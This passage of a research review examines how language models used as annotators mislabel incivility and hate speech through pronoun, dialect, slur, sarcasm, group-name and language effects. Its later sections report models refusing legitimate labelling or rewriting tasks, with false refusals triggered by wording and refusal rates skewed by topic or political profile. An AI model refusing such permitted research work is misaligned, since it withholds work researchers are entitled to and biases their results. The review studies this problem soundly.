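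- The models also over-flagged "you" on Wikipedia and Reddit, where the human labels explicitly covered attacks on the person addressed.

Accidental misses by raters are an unlikely explanation. If raters had narrowly missed a great deal of rudeness in comments with "you", single raters should have flagged those comments much more often than other comments, but they did so only slightly more often.

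The extra flags could still reflect a difference in standards. The raters had to decide whether a comment was likely to make them leave a discussion, and a person may find a remark rude but stay. The remark about lead paint would be uncivil under Coe, Kenski and Rains's definition, which concerns disrespectful tone. Yue and Vance show convincingly that the models differ from the crowd on what is toxic, but they provide weaker evidence that all the extra flags would be wrong in a study of incivility. Checking that would require labels from people who had practised with an incivility codebook.

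The editing experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares a model's labels for two nearly identical texts. Haiku labeled "Clearly, they ate lead paint chips as a child" not toxic, although it is about as disrespectful as the original. Even if the raters were too lenient with the original, a changed pronoun is a poor reason for the model to reverse its label.

### Why the earlier comment did not help

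Showing the models the comment being answered, so that they could recognise "you" as part of a normal reply, made the over-flagging worse. Haiku flagged 22% of replies when they were shown alone and 31% when they were shown with the earlier comment. Sonnet's share rose from 28% to 30%. People flagged fewer replies when they saw the earlier comment, as the relabelled replies show.

The word "you" explains less of the problem when both comments address someone. In these cases, Haiku wrongly flagged 36% of harmless replies one level down and 50% of those at least five levels down. After Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in both comments, the rates were still 30% and 41%. They conclude that, given an exchange, the models respond to more than the pronoun. The models may be treating other features of a back-and-forth, such as repeated objections, as signs of hostility, but the experiment did not test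 which features mattered.

The earlier comment also affected how models labelled replies that really were toxic. When the earlier comment was visible, Haiku flagged 73% of toxic replies to civil comments and 69% of toxic replies to toxic ones. Qwen's figures were 27% and 17%. Haiku had no such gap when the earlier comment was left out. Models apparently rate a rude reply as milder when it follows another rude comment, which is a problem for studies of whether incivility spreads between people.

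Changing the instructions did not solve the problem either. When Yue and Vance told Haiku that addressing someone directly is not toxic in itself, it flagged 20.4% of comments instead of 22.2%, but the false rise in toxicity with reply depth became steeper. Adding labelled examples or having the model reason at length before answering also made the rise steeper. The original prompt itself contains "you", in the question of whether a comment is likely to "make you leave a discussion", but rewording it in the third person made no clear difference.

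Models may do better when they label a whole conversation instead of one reply. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) used a language model to label discussions on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Annotators checked 200 conversations that the model had labeled toxic and found 7 mistakes, two of them involving users impatient about an unfixed bug. An older type of classifier often flagged isolated expressions of frustration regardless of the surrounding discussion.

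The 3.5% error rate is probably an underestimate. The 200 conversations excluded any that a separate checking program had marked as likely errors, and the annotators judged whether the model's label was correct instead of labelling the conversations from scratch. A label for a whole conversation also does not identify who was uncivil or whether the incivility occurred in a disagreement.

### Swear words and slurs

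Swear words and other offensive terms are a more familiar cause of false alarms. Wang and colleagues took 30,000 news comments that crowd annotators had not labeled toxic, from the same collection that Yue and Vance used. GPT-4o mini first sorted the comments by whether they contained offensive terms, and GPT-4o then judged whether each one was toxic.

| Harmless comments | Number | Wrongly flagged | False-alarm rate |
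|---|---|---|---|
| With offensive terms | 1,381 | 674 | 49% |
| Without offensive terms | 28,619 | 1,589 | 6% |

Comments with offensive terms were almost nine times as likely to be flagged, and all eleven models in the study had higher false-alarm rates on such comments. But these comments are so rare that 70% of GPT-4o's false alarms came from comments with no offensive terms.

The comparison may overstate the effect of the words themselves. Comments with offensive terms may be ruder in other ways, and the two GPT models may use the same standard for what is offensive. Unlike Yue and Vance, who edited out "you", Wang and colleagues did not edit out the offensive terms.

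One experiment tested the effect of topic by adding a short introduction saying the comment came from a discussion about politics. Compared with a neutral introduction, this raised the false-alarm rates of three models by only 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points. An introduction mentioning Republicans raised them by 0.2 to 1.2 points. In another experiment, adding "you" to harmless comments raised the flag rates of Haiku and Sonnet by about 5 to 6 points, although the two experiments used different models and prompts.

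*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that wrongly refused to rewrite hateful or toxic text in cleaner language. About 20% to 60% of the refused texts contained swearing, depending on the collection, so swearing is not necessary for a refusal. To tell whether swearing makes refusal more likely, we would also need to know how common it was in the texts that the models agreed to rewrite.

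Slurs are harder to interpret because members of the targeted group may use them among themselves with affection or pride. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay people or women. At least five annotators from the relevant community labelled each post. The annotators were told to assume that the writer belonged to the group, so their labels do not show how the same words would come across from an outsider.

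By majority vote, the annotators labeled about 59% of the posts as reclaimed uses, meaning the writer used the slur in this friendly or proud way. Kappa between the systems and the majority vote ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Calling every post reclaimed would have matched the majority vote about 59% of the time, and only two systems did better, both with extra definitions in the prompt. Agreement was worst for the slur against Black people, with nearly every system close to or below chance.

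WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and almost every derogatory one. Its developers built it to check conversations with chatbots, so this result is weak evidence of how a model with a suitable codebook would label comments. Several other systems report only whether a text breaks a safety policy, and Chance and Chang converted a reported violation into the label "derogatory". General-purpose models that labeled reclaimed use directly also agreed poorly with the annotators.

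Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved the labels of four systems but worsened those of Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, improved the most, with its F1 for reclaimed use rising from 0.45 to 0.64. But the probability it gave to a policy violation fell for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed use and 0.06 for derogatory use. Much of its improvement therefore came from flagging fewer posts of both kinds, which increases the risk of missing real abuse.

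Writers also sometimes repeat a slur or insult to quote or condemn it. In Green and colleagues' study, for example, GPT-4 misread a complaint about being called a liar. Chance and Chang asked models to choose among eight contexts for each slur, including quotation, counter-speech and sarcasm. Most models did better overall when given definitions, but WildChat then used only three of the eight categories, regardless of the post's content.

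### Sarcasm and implied insults

A writer can also insult people without using any offensive words. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) describes hate speech that relies on sarcasm or metaphor, and argues that detection methods should distinguish cases by how much they depend on context. A model that has learned to look beyond offensive words may also flag harmless text because it is sarcastic.

*SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026) tested this on 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish discussion site. Three native speakers labelled each entry for sarcasm and for hate speech. The hate speech label included negative generalisations about groups, so it overlaps with intolerance. One harmless sarcastic entry appears under the title "Do the Freemasons or the Jews rule the world?" and answers that minibus and taxi drivers do.

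GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B labelled the entries using a written definition. BERTurk, a smaller Turkish model, was trained on labelled tweets. The error rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall, and BERTurk's are averages over five training runs.

| Model | False alarms, literal entries | False alarms, sarcastic entries | Misses, literal entries | Misses, sarcastic entries |
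|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 55% | 1% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 60% | 2% | 24% |
| BERTurk | 20% | 23% | 18% | 60% |

Metin and Keküllüoğlu found that the large models raised more false alarms and missed more hate speech when entries were sarcastic. GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate doubled. The large models often mistook sarcastic political criticism for hate speech. BERTurk mainly missed hateful entries when they were sarcastic.

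The sarcastic and literal entries were different texts, so some of the difference may come from their subject matter. The researchers also looked for discussions likely to be hostile, which probably raises all the false-alarm rates. Even so, the apparent amount of hate speech depended heavily on the model. Of the 201 sarcastic entries, the human annotators labelled 47% as hateful, BERTurk about 31% and GPT-4.1 68%.

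## Training data, model family and size

A language model learns from its training data which wording often accompanies hostility, so gaps and prejudices in the data can reappear in its labels. Most developers publish little about this data, so researchers usually have to infer its effects by varying the dialect, target or language of a text and comparing the labels. Comparisons between models are harder to interpret because two models rarely differ in only one respect.

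### Dialect

African-American English is a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that in several widely used hate-speech datasets, human annotators tended to rate tweets with markers of the dialect as more toxic. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect as offensive.

Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had language models including GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate-speech datasets. They trained classifiers on the labels for each dataset and ran the classifiers on tweets in African-American and Standard American English. The classifiers assigned tweets in African-American English to categories such as hate, abuse and racism more often, and had a higher false-alarm rate on these tweets.

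Random mistakes in training labels tend to cancel out, but a classifier learns mistakes that follow a pattern. If GPT-4 labels harmless tweets as hateful slightly more often when they contain features of African-American English, a classifier trained on thousands of its labels can learn to treat those features as signs of hate. Researchers who use a large model to label training data for a cheaper one, as Hakimi and colleagues did, can pass on such a bias without noticing it.

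The false-alarm rate is better evidence of bias than the share of tweets flagged, because tweets in two dialects may differ in content. However, this rate depends on the reference labels. If human annotators wrongly labelled some harmless tweets in African-American English as hateful, a classifier that flags the same tweets is scored as correct, and the real gap between the dialects is larger than the measured one.

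Naming the dialect had opposite effects on people and models. Sap and colleagues found that human annotators were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when they knew it was in African-American English. When Okpala and Cheng mentioned the dialect in the prompt, the models assigned more of these tweets to the hateful categories. People may have used the information to reinterpret words that would be rude in their own dialect, while the dialect's name may have been one more cue that the models associate with offence.

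Models may also understand African American Language less well than the English taught in American schools. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) tested six language models on filling in missing phrases and translating between the two, and the models did worse with African American Language. *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) attributes biases in models' labels to the subjective judgements of the people who annotated their training data. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data of models such as GPT-4o to check it.

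### Hostility towards women in politics

Stoll, Yu, Andrich and Domahidi (2025) compared how BERT, GPT-4 and Llama 3 label incivility towards female and male German politicians, using more than 24,000 comments from YouTube and X. According to a summary from the team's university, TU Ilmenau (*New publication in Communication Methods and Measures*, 2025), the models were good at flagging open insults and vulgarity but often missed stereotyping and discrimination, particularly against women.

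This weakness matters more for women because they receive more of this kind of abuse. In a study of more than 23 million tweets sent to American, British, German and Spanish politicians, reported by Newcastle University (2025), women received more identity-based attacks than their colleagues. The study also used machine learning, so the real difference may be larger if its classifier missed subtle attacks too.

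A model can undercount hostility towards women even if it detects each kind of attack equally well for both sexes. In an invented example, women and men each receive 120 uncivil comments, and the model detects 90% of insults and 40% of identity-based attacks, whoever the target is.

| Target | Insults | Identity-based attacks | Uncivil comments | Found by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 | 60 | 120 | 54 + 24 = 78 |
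| Men | 100 | 20 | 120 | 90 + 8 = 98 |

A researcher using these labels would conclude that men receive about a quarter more abuse than women. To correct the error, they would need miss rates for each kind of attack as well as for each sex. Stoll and colleagues' results suggest that an overall F1 score would not reveal the problem, because open insults can dominate the score.

### How the name of a group changes the score

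Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, isolated the effect of the targeted group on scores by building sentences from templates such as "All [group] are [hateful phrase]", some followed by a call to exclude or harm the group. They inserted the names of 125 groups, including slurs, so each group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences. Seven systems scored every sentence from 0 to 1: four general language models, Perspective, and two moderation endpoints, which are services OpenAI and Mistral built to filter content.

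The table shows the average scores for two of the groups. The last column is the difference between them.

| System | "Christians" | "Woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation endpoint | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Perspective | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

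The name of the group had little effect on the scores from Mistral's endpoint but a large effect on those from OpenAI's. Comparing the two columns within a row is safer than comparing rows, because the systems' scores measure different things. Perspective's score estimates toxicity, the endpoints' scores are confidence levels that a text breaks a rule, and the language models' scores are ratings on a scale. The cutoffs also differ. Judging by its output, Mistral's endpoint flags texts that score above 0.629, and OpenAI's flags those above about 0.40.

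A large difference in scores between groups can be correct. Fasching and Lelkes define hate speech as disparagement based on protected characteristics such as race or gender. These usually include religion but not being "woke", so a system using such a definition should score the two sets of sentences differently. In a study of incivility, though, the same insult is equally disrespectful whichever group it targets, and a tool with OpenAI's pattern would make one side of a political argument look more abused than the other. The researchers gave the language models no definition, to see which standards the models apply by default. A codebook might have reduced the differences.

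The results for positive sentences are harder to defend. Mistral's endpoint scored positive statements about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at 0.03 or less. Praise for the Klan may well be objectionable, but a near-maximum score suggests that Mistral's scores depended more on the name of the group than on what the sentence said. Positive sentences containing slurs against Black people scored at least 0.855 with Claude and at most 0.142 with OpenAI's endpoint. Claude and OpenAI's endpoint could therefore give very different labels to a comment that reports or condemns abuse, although the templates did not include such comments.

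GPT-4o (0.569) and Perspective (0.514) gave the hateful sentences lower average scores, which Fasching and Lelkes describe as the most measured approach. Every sentence in that part of the study was hateful by design, so the lower scores could equally mean that these systems would miss more hate speech. The templates also leave out the sarcasm, context and argument of real comments, so the scores are weak evidence of how often the systems would err on a real forum.

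### Human and model biases by target

Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, asked whether models reproduce how human labels vary with the target of a post. They used 135,556 labels that 8,472 people had given to posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube, then had Solar, a small open model, relabel the posts. For each human label, the prompt assigned Solar a persona, telling it to act as a person with the annotator's age, gender, religion and other attributes.

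The study compares each group of annotators with everyone else who labelled the same posts about the same target. It reports two measures:

- Intensity = (labels rating the post as more hateful − labels rating it as less hateful) / all differing labels
- Prevalence = all differing labels / all labels

With Christian personas, for example, Solar's labels for posts about bisexual people had an intensity of −0.84 and a prevalence of 0.27. This means that in about 25 of every 100 comparisons, Solar rated the post as less hateful with a Christian persona than with other personas. It rated the post as more hateful in 2 and the same in 73.

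Human labels differed significantly in 900 of 1,950 combinations of annotator group and target, but Solar's differed in only 65. In the 36 combinations where both differed, the intensity of Solar's bias was unrelated to that of the human bias (correlation −0.105). Male annotators and male personas both rated posts about gay people as more hateful than other annotators did. Overall, however, personas poorly predicted the views of the people they represented. Three other small models gave similar results.

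The lower number does not show that Solar is fairer than people. The measure compares personas with each other, so it would show no bias if Solar missed hate speech against migrant workers under every persona. The personas seldom changed Solar's labels, even on posts that had divided the human annotators, where its labels with and without a persona agreed with a kappa of 0.72. A study of Solar's own bias by target would need to compare its miss and false-alarm rates across targets, using labels from people who shared a codebook as the reference.

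Political personas can have a stronger effect. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, when given left-wing or right-wing personas, detected more hate speech against the persona's own side. Larger models also gave more similar labels across personas with similar politics. Solar's personas may have mattered so little because it is much smaller than these two models, but the two studies also used different personas and texts. A researcher who wants one consistent standard has good reason to leave personas out of the prompt.

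### Languages other than English

In González-Bustamante's benchmark, models labelled toxicity far less accurately in Chinese than in English. Limited training data may explain poor results in some languages, but so may differences in the comments, the annotators and local ideas of rudeness.

Kermani, Oudlajani and colleagues (2026), in *Old wine in old glasses*, tested seven OpenAI models on popular Persian tweets from the protests that followed the death of Mahsa Amini in Iran in 2022. Five trained coders had labelled each tweet as an insult, a threat, pejorative speech (disparagement without profanity) or neutral. The models labelled 2,086 of the tweets twice, once with English instructions and once with the same instructions in Persian. The table shows F1 averaged over the four labels, weighted by how common each was.

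| Model | English prompt | Persian prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| o1 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| o1-mini | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| o3-mini | 0.49 | 0.44 |

Translating the prompt made almost no difference to performance, except that o3-mini did somewhat worse with the Persian version. The Persian prompt cost more with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 because OpenAI charges by the token, a small piece of text, and these models used about 40% more of them. Because the tweets were in Persian both times, the experiment does not show whether the models would have done better on similar tweets in English.

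ParsBERT, a much smaller model trained on Persian text, reached an F1 of 0.69, and 0.78 after the researchers added more examples of threats. The first figure is the fairer one to compare with the language models' scores, because their test set had the same mix of labels as ParsBERT's first one. The later test set contained many more threats, most of which ParsBERT had flagged before people checked them. ParsBERT had also learned from about 16,700 labelled tweets, while the OpenAI models received only instructions. The result shows that labelled examples from the same collection help, but not whether ParsBERT's design or its Persian training text did.

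The coders could also see images, replies and details about the author that the models could not. They labelled a tweet reading "It was beautiful. I liked it" as pejorative because of an attached image. Removing tweets that depended on such material raised GPT-4.1's F1 by only 0.02, so the missing material explains little of its poor score.

The breadth of the category probably explains more. GPT-4.5 labelled as neutral a tweet saying that the regime had trapped elite students in a university car park and wanted to slaughter them. Kermani and colleagues count this as an error because the tweet disparages the regime. GPT-4.5's answer is at least defensible under Coe, Kenski and Rains's definition, which requires needless disrespect. GPT-4.1 tended to make the opposite error, labelling as pejorative tweets that the coders considered neutral. The two models had almost the same F1, but GPT-4.5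 would make the protest debate look milder than the coders did, while GPT-4.1 would make it look harsher.

In *Hotter and Colder*, Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson (2025) had GPT-4o mini rate about 800,000 Icelandic blog comments from 1 to 5 on qualities such as toxicity and sarcasm. For each quality, volunteers then answered a yes-or-no question about a selection of the comments.

| Quality | Alpha between people | Kappa between GPT-4o mini and people |
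|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Toxicity | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Hate speech | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Sarcasm | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Sympathy | 0.53 | 0.25 |

These figures overstate how well the model performs. Of the 1,200 comments chosen for each quality, GPT-4o mini had rated 1,100 either 1 or 5, so the volunteers saw few borderline cases. The researchers also dropped comments on which the volunteers tied. The volunteers were told to use their own judgement, but they could choose to see how their answers compared with the model's, so some may have drifted towards its standard.

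The low figure for sympathy may come from translation. Icelandic speakers tend to use *samúð* for condolences after a death, so the volunteers probably used a narrower sense of sympathy than the model did. Words such as "rude" or "uncivil" may also shift in meaning between languages, and a researcher can mistake the result for a failure to understand the comments. A definition with local examples would help to distinguish the two problems.

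Models can do well in languages other than English. In *Digital Guardians* (2025), GPT-4o detected hate speech in German newspaper comments better than Perspective or OpenAI's moderation tool. Larger models may be better at applying what they have learned to another language. Choucair, Kathirgamalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Transformative Tools, Emerging Challenges*, report preliminary results on detecting stance, meaning which side a text takes. GPT-4o remained accurate in Portuguese, while Mistral 7B did worse outside English. Small models were competitive on some English tasks after training on English examples, so a small model's results in English may be a poor guide to its performance in other languages.

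### Earlier exposure to the test data

A model may have been trained on a benchmark's comments and labels. Kermani and colleagues note that strong results on public datasets may then reflect memorization and fail to carry over to new comments. DEBAGREEMENT's labelled Reddit pairs, for instance, came out in 2021, years before most of the models used in the studies described here.

For some studies, dates can rule out the possibility that a model was trained on the test data. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on posts about the American election that appeared on X between October 2024 and July 2025. Five of the models had training data that ended before the first post. Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ran until January 2025, so it could have included some of the posts, but not the human labels, which the researchers collected in September 2025.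 On hate speech, Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels matched the human labels less closely than those of any other model, so any exposure to the posts gave it no obvious advantage.

A model trained before an event may not recognise the names, slogans and coded insults that come out of it. A researcher who labels a sample of recent comments can test whether the model follows current references, and also avoids the problem of memorised answers.

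### Family and size

The election study compares a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. All six labelled 97,696 posts with the same prompt, which defined hate speech as hostility based on identity or false statements that damage someone's reputation. This definition is broader than most because it includes libel. Three crowd workers also labelled each of 1,000 randomly chosen posts. The table shows each model's agreement (kappa) with the workers' majority label for hate speech.

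| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | GPT-4o mini: 0.36 | GPT-4o: 0.46 |
| Gemini (Google) | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 0.43 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.28 |
| Llama (Meta) | Llama 3.1 8B: 0.38 | Llama 3.3 70B: 0.39 |

The larger model did better in one family, worse in another and about the same in the third. These differences are uncertain because hate speech was rare. If about 6% of the 1,000 posts were hateful, which is within the range of shares that the models labeled hateful, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.07. The gap between the two GPT models could therefore be due to chance, and the larger gap between the Gemini models is not conclusive either.

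The models flagged between 4.3% and 8.6% of posts as hate speech, so a researcher's choice of model could double the apparent amount. Even so, the models agreed with one another (mean kappa 0.62) more than any of them agreed with people. The crowd labels were noisy (mean kappa 0.32 between pairs of workers), which limits how well any model could match them. The models may also share a standard that differs from the crowd's. If so, a majority vote among them would not remove the errors they share.

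Missing answers make the hate-speech counts more uncertain. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave no hate-speech label for 3,989 posts, about 4% of the collection, although it almost always answered the questions on conspiracy, sensationalism and speculation. The unlabeled posts nearly equal the lowest of the six hate-speech counts in number. If safety measures blocked the most offensive posts, Gemini's count could be far too low.

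Wang and colleagues chose the pairs to compare model size, but the paired models also differ in other ways. The two Gemini models come from different generations, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons step by step by default. The Llama models come from different releases. OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their models, so the study relies on outside estimates, such as 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o. The models label text differently, but the study does not establish that size causes the differences.

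Models of similar size can perform very differently. In Giorgi and colleagues' test without personas, Starling, with 7 billion parameters, matched the human label 75% of the time, compared with 59% for Llama 3, with 8 billion. Stolwijk and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of size by testing two Llama 3.1 models with the same prompt on comments about television news, although Meta may not have trained the two in exactly the same way. The larger model flagged more than twice as many comments as the smaller one, with similar accuracy, so the main difference was its lower threshold for incivility.

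In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), four models labelled three hate-speech datasets using personas with different personality types. The choice of model strongly affected the results. Ministral-8B often disagreed with the human labels on 70% or more of the texts in one dataset. Random guessing between two labels would disagree on about half, which suggests that the model was applying the category differently from the annotators, not just misreading the texts.

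No study here isolates the effect of architecture, the internal design of a model. ParsBERT and GPT-4.1 differ in architecture, but also in size, training text and access to labelled tweets. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama differ in their data, size, later training and safety measures. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) conclude that differences between models in hate-speech detection reflect the whole system as deployed and should not be explained by safety training alone. To identify a single cause, researchers would need to train several versions of one model, changing one thing at a time, which few can afford.

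### Reasoning before the answer

Some models can generate a chain of reasoning before they give a label. In the Persian study, o1, which is built to do this, had a lower F1 than GPT-4.1 and took much longer: 59 hours for the 2,086 tweets with the English prompt, compared with one hour for GPT-4.1. These are separate models, so the comparison does not show that the reasoning itself failed to help.

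Hakimi and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 on German TikTok comments with reasoning switched on and off, which provides cleaner evidence because the model stayed the same. Reasoning barely changed the share of comments that Qwen3.5 flagged or its miss rate. This may be because careful reasoning can still lead to the wrong label if the model applies a different standard from the annotators'.

### Temperature and changing versions

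The temperature setting affects whether a model gives the same label twice. Suppose a model gives the label "uncivil" a probability of 55% for one comment and 95% for another. At temperature 1 it picks labels in proportion to their probabilities, so the chance that two runs agree on the first comment is 0.55² + 0.45², or about 50%. For the second comment, the chance is about 90%. At temperature 0 the model always chooses the more likely label, so it should label both comments "uncivil" every time.

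Fasching and Lelkes used temperature 0 where they could, and Wang and colleagues used it throughout. This setting makes results easier to reproduce, but it hides whether a label was a close call or a confident one. It does not make the labels more accurate, since a model that mistakes a dialect for hostility will repeat the mistake. Results from a company's servers can still vary, because small differences in calculation can change the label of a borderline comment.

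A fixed temperature does not make a study repeatable if the model itself changes. Fasching and Lelkes used an OpenAI endpoint called "omni-moderation-latest", which can point to a newer model after an update. Anyone who repeats the study with that endpoint may be testing a different model, as happened to researchers when Jigsaw updated Perspective. Wang and colleagues used dated versions of OpenAI's models, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", which avoids this problem while OpenAI keeps them available. They had to use Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google retired Gemini 1.5 Pro during their study.

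Readers can't always tell which model produced a set of labels. The Persian study lists GPT-4o mini among its methods but reports results for "o4-mini", the name of a different OpenAI model that reasons before answering. The number of tokens used is close to GPT-4o's and far below that of the reasoning models, so the results almost certainly belong to GPT-4o mini. Researchers can save the exact file of an open model and rerun it years later. With a hosted model, they can save its labels for a fixed set of comments and repeat the labelling before each new round of data. This would reveal changes in the model before researchers mistook them for changes in the debate.

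## Safety training, guardrails and refusals

Developers train language models not to write insults, threats or hate speech. A model that labels incivility has to process that kind of text, so this training could also change its labels.

Safety training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including polite refusals of harmful requests. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Developers also add guardrails, such as standing instructions and filters that block requests or replies. These methods do not normally reward a model for applying a researcher's codebook correctly, and they could distort labels in four ways.

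| Distortion | Invented example | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| No label | A comment full of slurs gets the reply "I can't help with this content" | The comment drops out |
| Avoiding the harmful label | "Only a moron would want traffic there" is civil | Too little incivility |
| Overusing the harmful label | "He called me a moron, which hurt" is uncivil | Too much incivility |
| Choosing the neutral label | "They must never close Mill Street" is neutral | Opinion looks less divided |

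Particular words may trigger some of these errors. Safety fine-tuning pairs harmful requests with refusals, and Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that the model learns to associate refusal with the wording of those requests. It then refuses harmless requests that share the wording. A model might therefore refuse to annotate a comment that quotes an insult to condemn it.

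Training could also shift the probability of the label "uncivil" in the same direction for every comment. Suppose a model gives a comment a 60% probability of being uncivil, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If training divides the odds of "uncivil" by 2.7, the probability falls to 36% and the label changes to civil. The label also changes for every other comment that the model had placed between 50% and 73%, although the ranking of comments from mildest to rudest stays the same. Training that made "uncivil" more likely would instead change some labels from civil to uncivil.

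### Refusals as missing labels

GPT-4o mini refused to label 144 of 487 memes in a hate-speech detection test in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025). The main scores cover only the 70% of memes that the model labelled.

Other models refuse far less often. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), which also tested hate-speech detection on images with text, most models refused a negligible number of items. The researchers excluded those items from the scores too. The refused items included both hateful and harmless ones, such as satire that displayed a hate symbol.

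Dropping the comments a model refuses to label biases the sample if the model refuses uncivil comments more often than civil ones. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comments, 100 are uncivil. A model refuses to label 40 of these and 20 of the civil comments, and labels the rest correctly.

| Treatment of the 60 refusals | Share of comments counted as uncivil |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 60 / 940 = 6.4% |
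| Count them as civil | 60 / 1,000 = 6.0% |
| Count them as uncivil | 120 / 1,000 = 12.0% |
| Have people label them | 100 / 1,000 = 10.0% |

Dropping the refusals also overstates the model's recall, which is 100% on the comments it labelled even though it found only 60 of the 100 uncivil comments. A researcher who cannot have people label the refused comments can at least report the range from 6% to 12%, which requires no assumption about why the model refused.

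*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had models edit social media posts, some of which contained hate speech, and removed refusals to avoid biasing its results. This makes sense in an editing task, because a refusal message is not an edited post. But the remaining posts are probably milder than the original collection, and that difference would affect the main result of a study of incivility.

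Refusals in other tasks vary with the content of the request. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* reports that nine models refused between 2.7% and 32.5% of requests to rewrite hateful or toxic text in cleaner language. The rates were highest in a collection with many names of social groups. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models asked to write toxic text refused less often when the text was about dominant groups than when it was about marginalised ones.

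Current models also refuse some topics much more than others. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) asked models to write biographies of simulated people with various political profiles. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of the requests overall, but 72% of those about abortion and only 2.5% of those about Ukraine. It also refused conservative profiles more often than liberal ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% overall and 17% on abortion. Models probably refuse less often when they only have to choose a label. But if the same topics caused refusals in labelling, a researcher comparing debates about abortion and Ukraine would lose many more comments from the abortion debate.

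### Recording a refusal

Researchers usually detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" or by having another model classify the replies. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a model judge's decisions on whether a model had complied matched the human labels for 95 of 100 replies (kappa 0.857).

Partial refusals, which include both an answer and a disclaimer, are harder to classify than full ones. In the study of selective refusal, automatic classification reached an F1 of 98.4% for full refusals but only 55.9% for partial ones. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), people checked 500 replies that a model judge had classified as refusals and found a substantive answer in 27% of them. The same mistake in a labelling project would mean discarding usable labels.

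The opposite mistake is to extract a label from a reply that doesn't give one. "I can't say whether this is uncivil or civil" contains both labels, and a script that takes the last one would record "civil". Researchers can avoid this by saving the full replies, coding refusals as a separate category, and reporting how many there are for each topic or group they compare.

If models refuse to label the worst comments, recording those refusals as "harmless" would lower recall most for those comments. An audit presented at a workshop of CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, found lower recall for the most inflammatory language. If limited skill were the cause, recall would normally be higher for such language, because crude abuse should be easier to recognise than a subtle insult. Hidden refusals could explain the result, as could a tendency to avoid the harmful label. A researcher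 can distinguish between these explanations by calculating recall at each level of severity twice, once with refusals counted as misses and once with refusals excluded.

### Too few harmful labels or too many

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested whether models give socially acceptable labels instead of accurate ones, as survey respondents sometimes do with their answers. Three open models with 7 billion parameters each (Zephyr, Mistral-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Instruct) labelled tweets for hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony, using four prompts for each task.

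The table shows the results for the two harmful labels with the plainest prompt. The number of offensive tweets is calculated from the published error rates and F1 scores, which fit 240 out of 860 tweets.

| Task and model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Share flagged | Share in reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech: Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Hate speech: Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% | 43.0% |
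| Hate speech: Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% | 43.0% |
| Offensive: Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% | 9.8% | 27.9% |
| Offensive: Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% | 31.0% | 27.9% |
| Offensive: Qwen | 26.3% | 18.1% | 33.6% | 27.9% |

Zephyr missed almost three quarters of the offensive tweets, while Mistral labelled 60% of the harmless tweets as hate speech. Kotte uses "leniency bias" for Zephyr's pattern of many misses and few false alarms, and "overcorrection" for Mistral's and Qwen's pattern of few misses and many false alarms. A third type of error, "neutrality bias", appeared in the abortion task.

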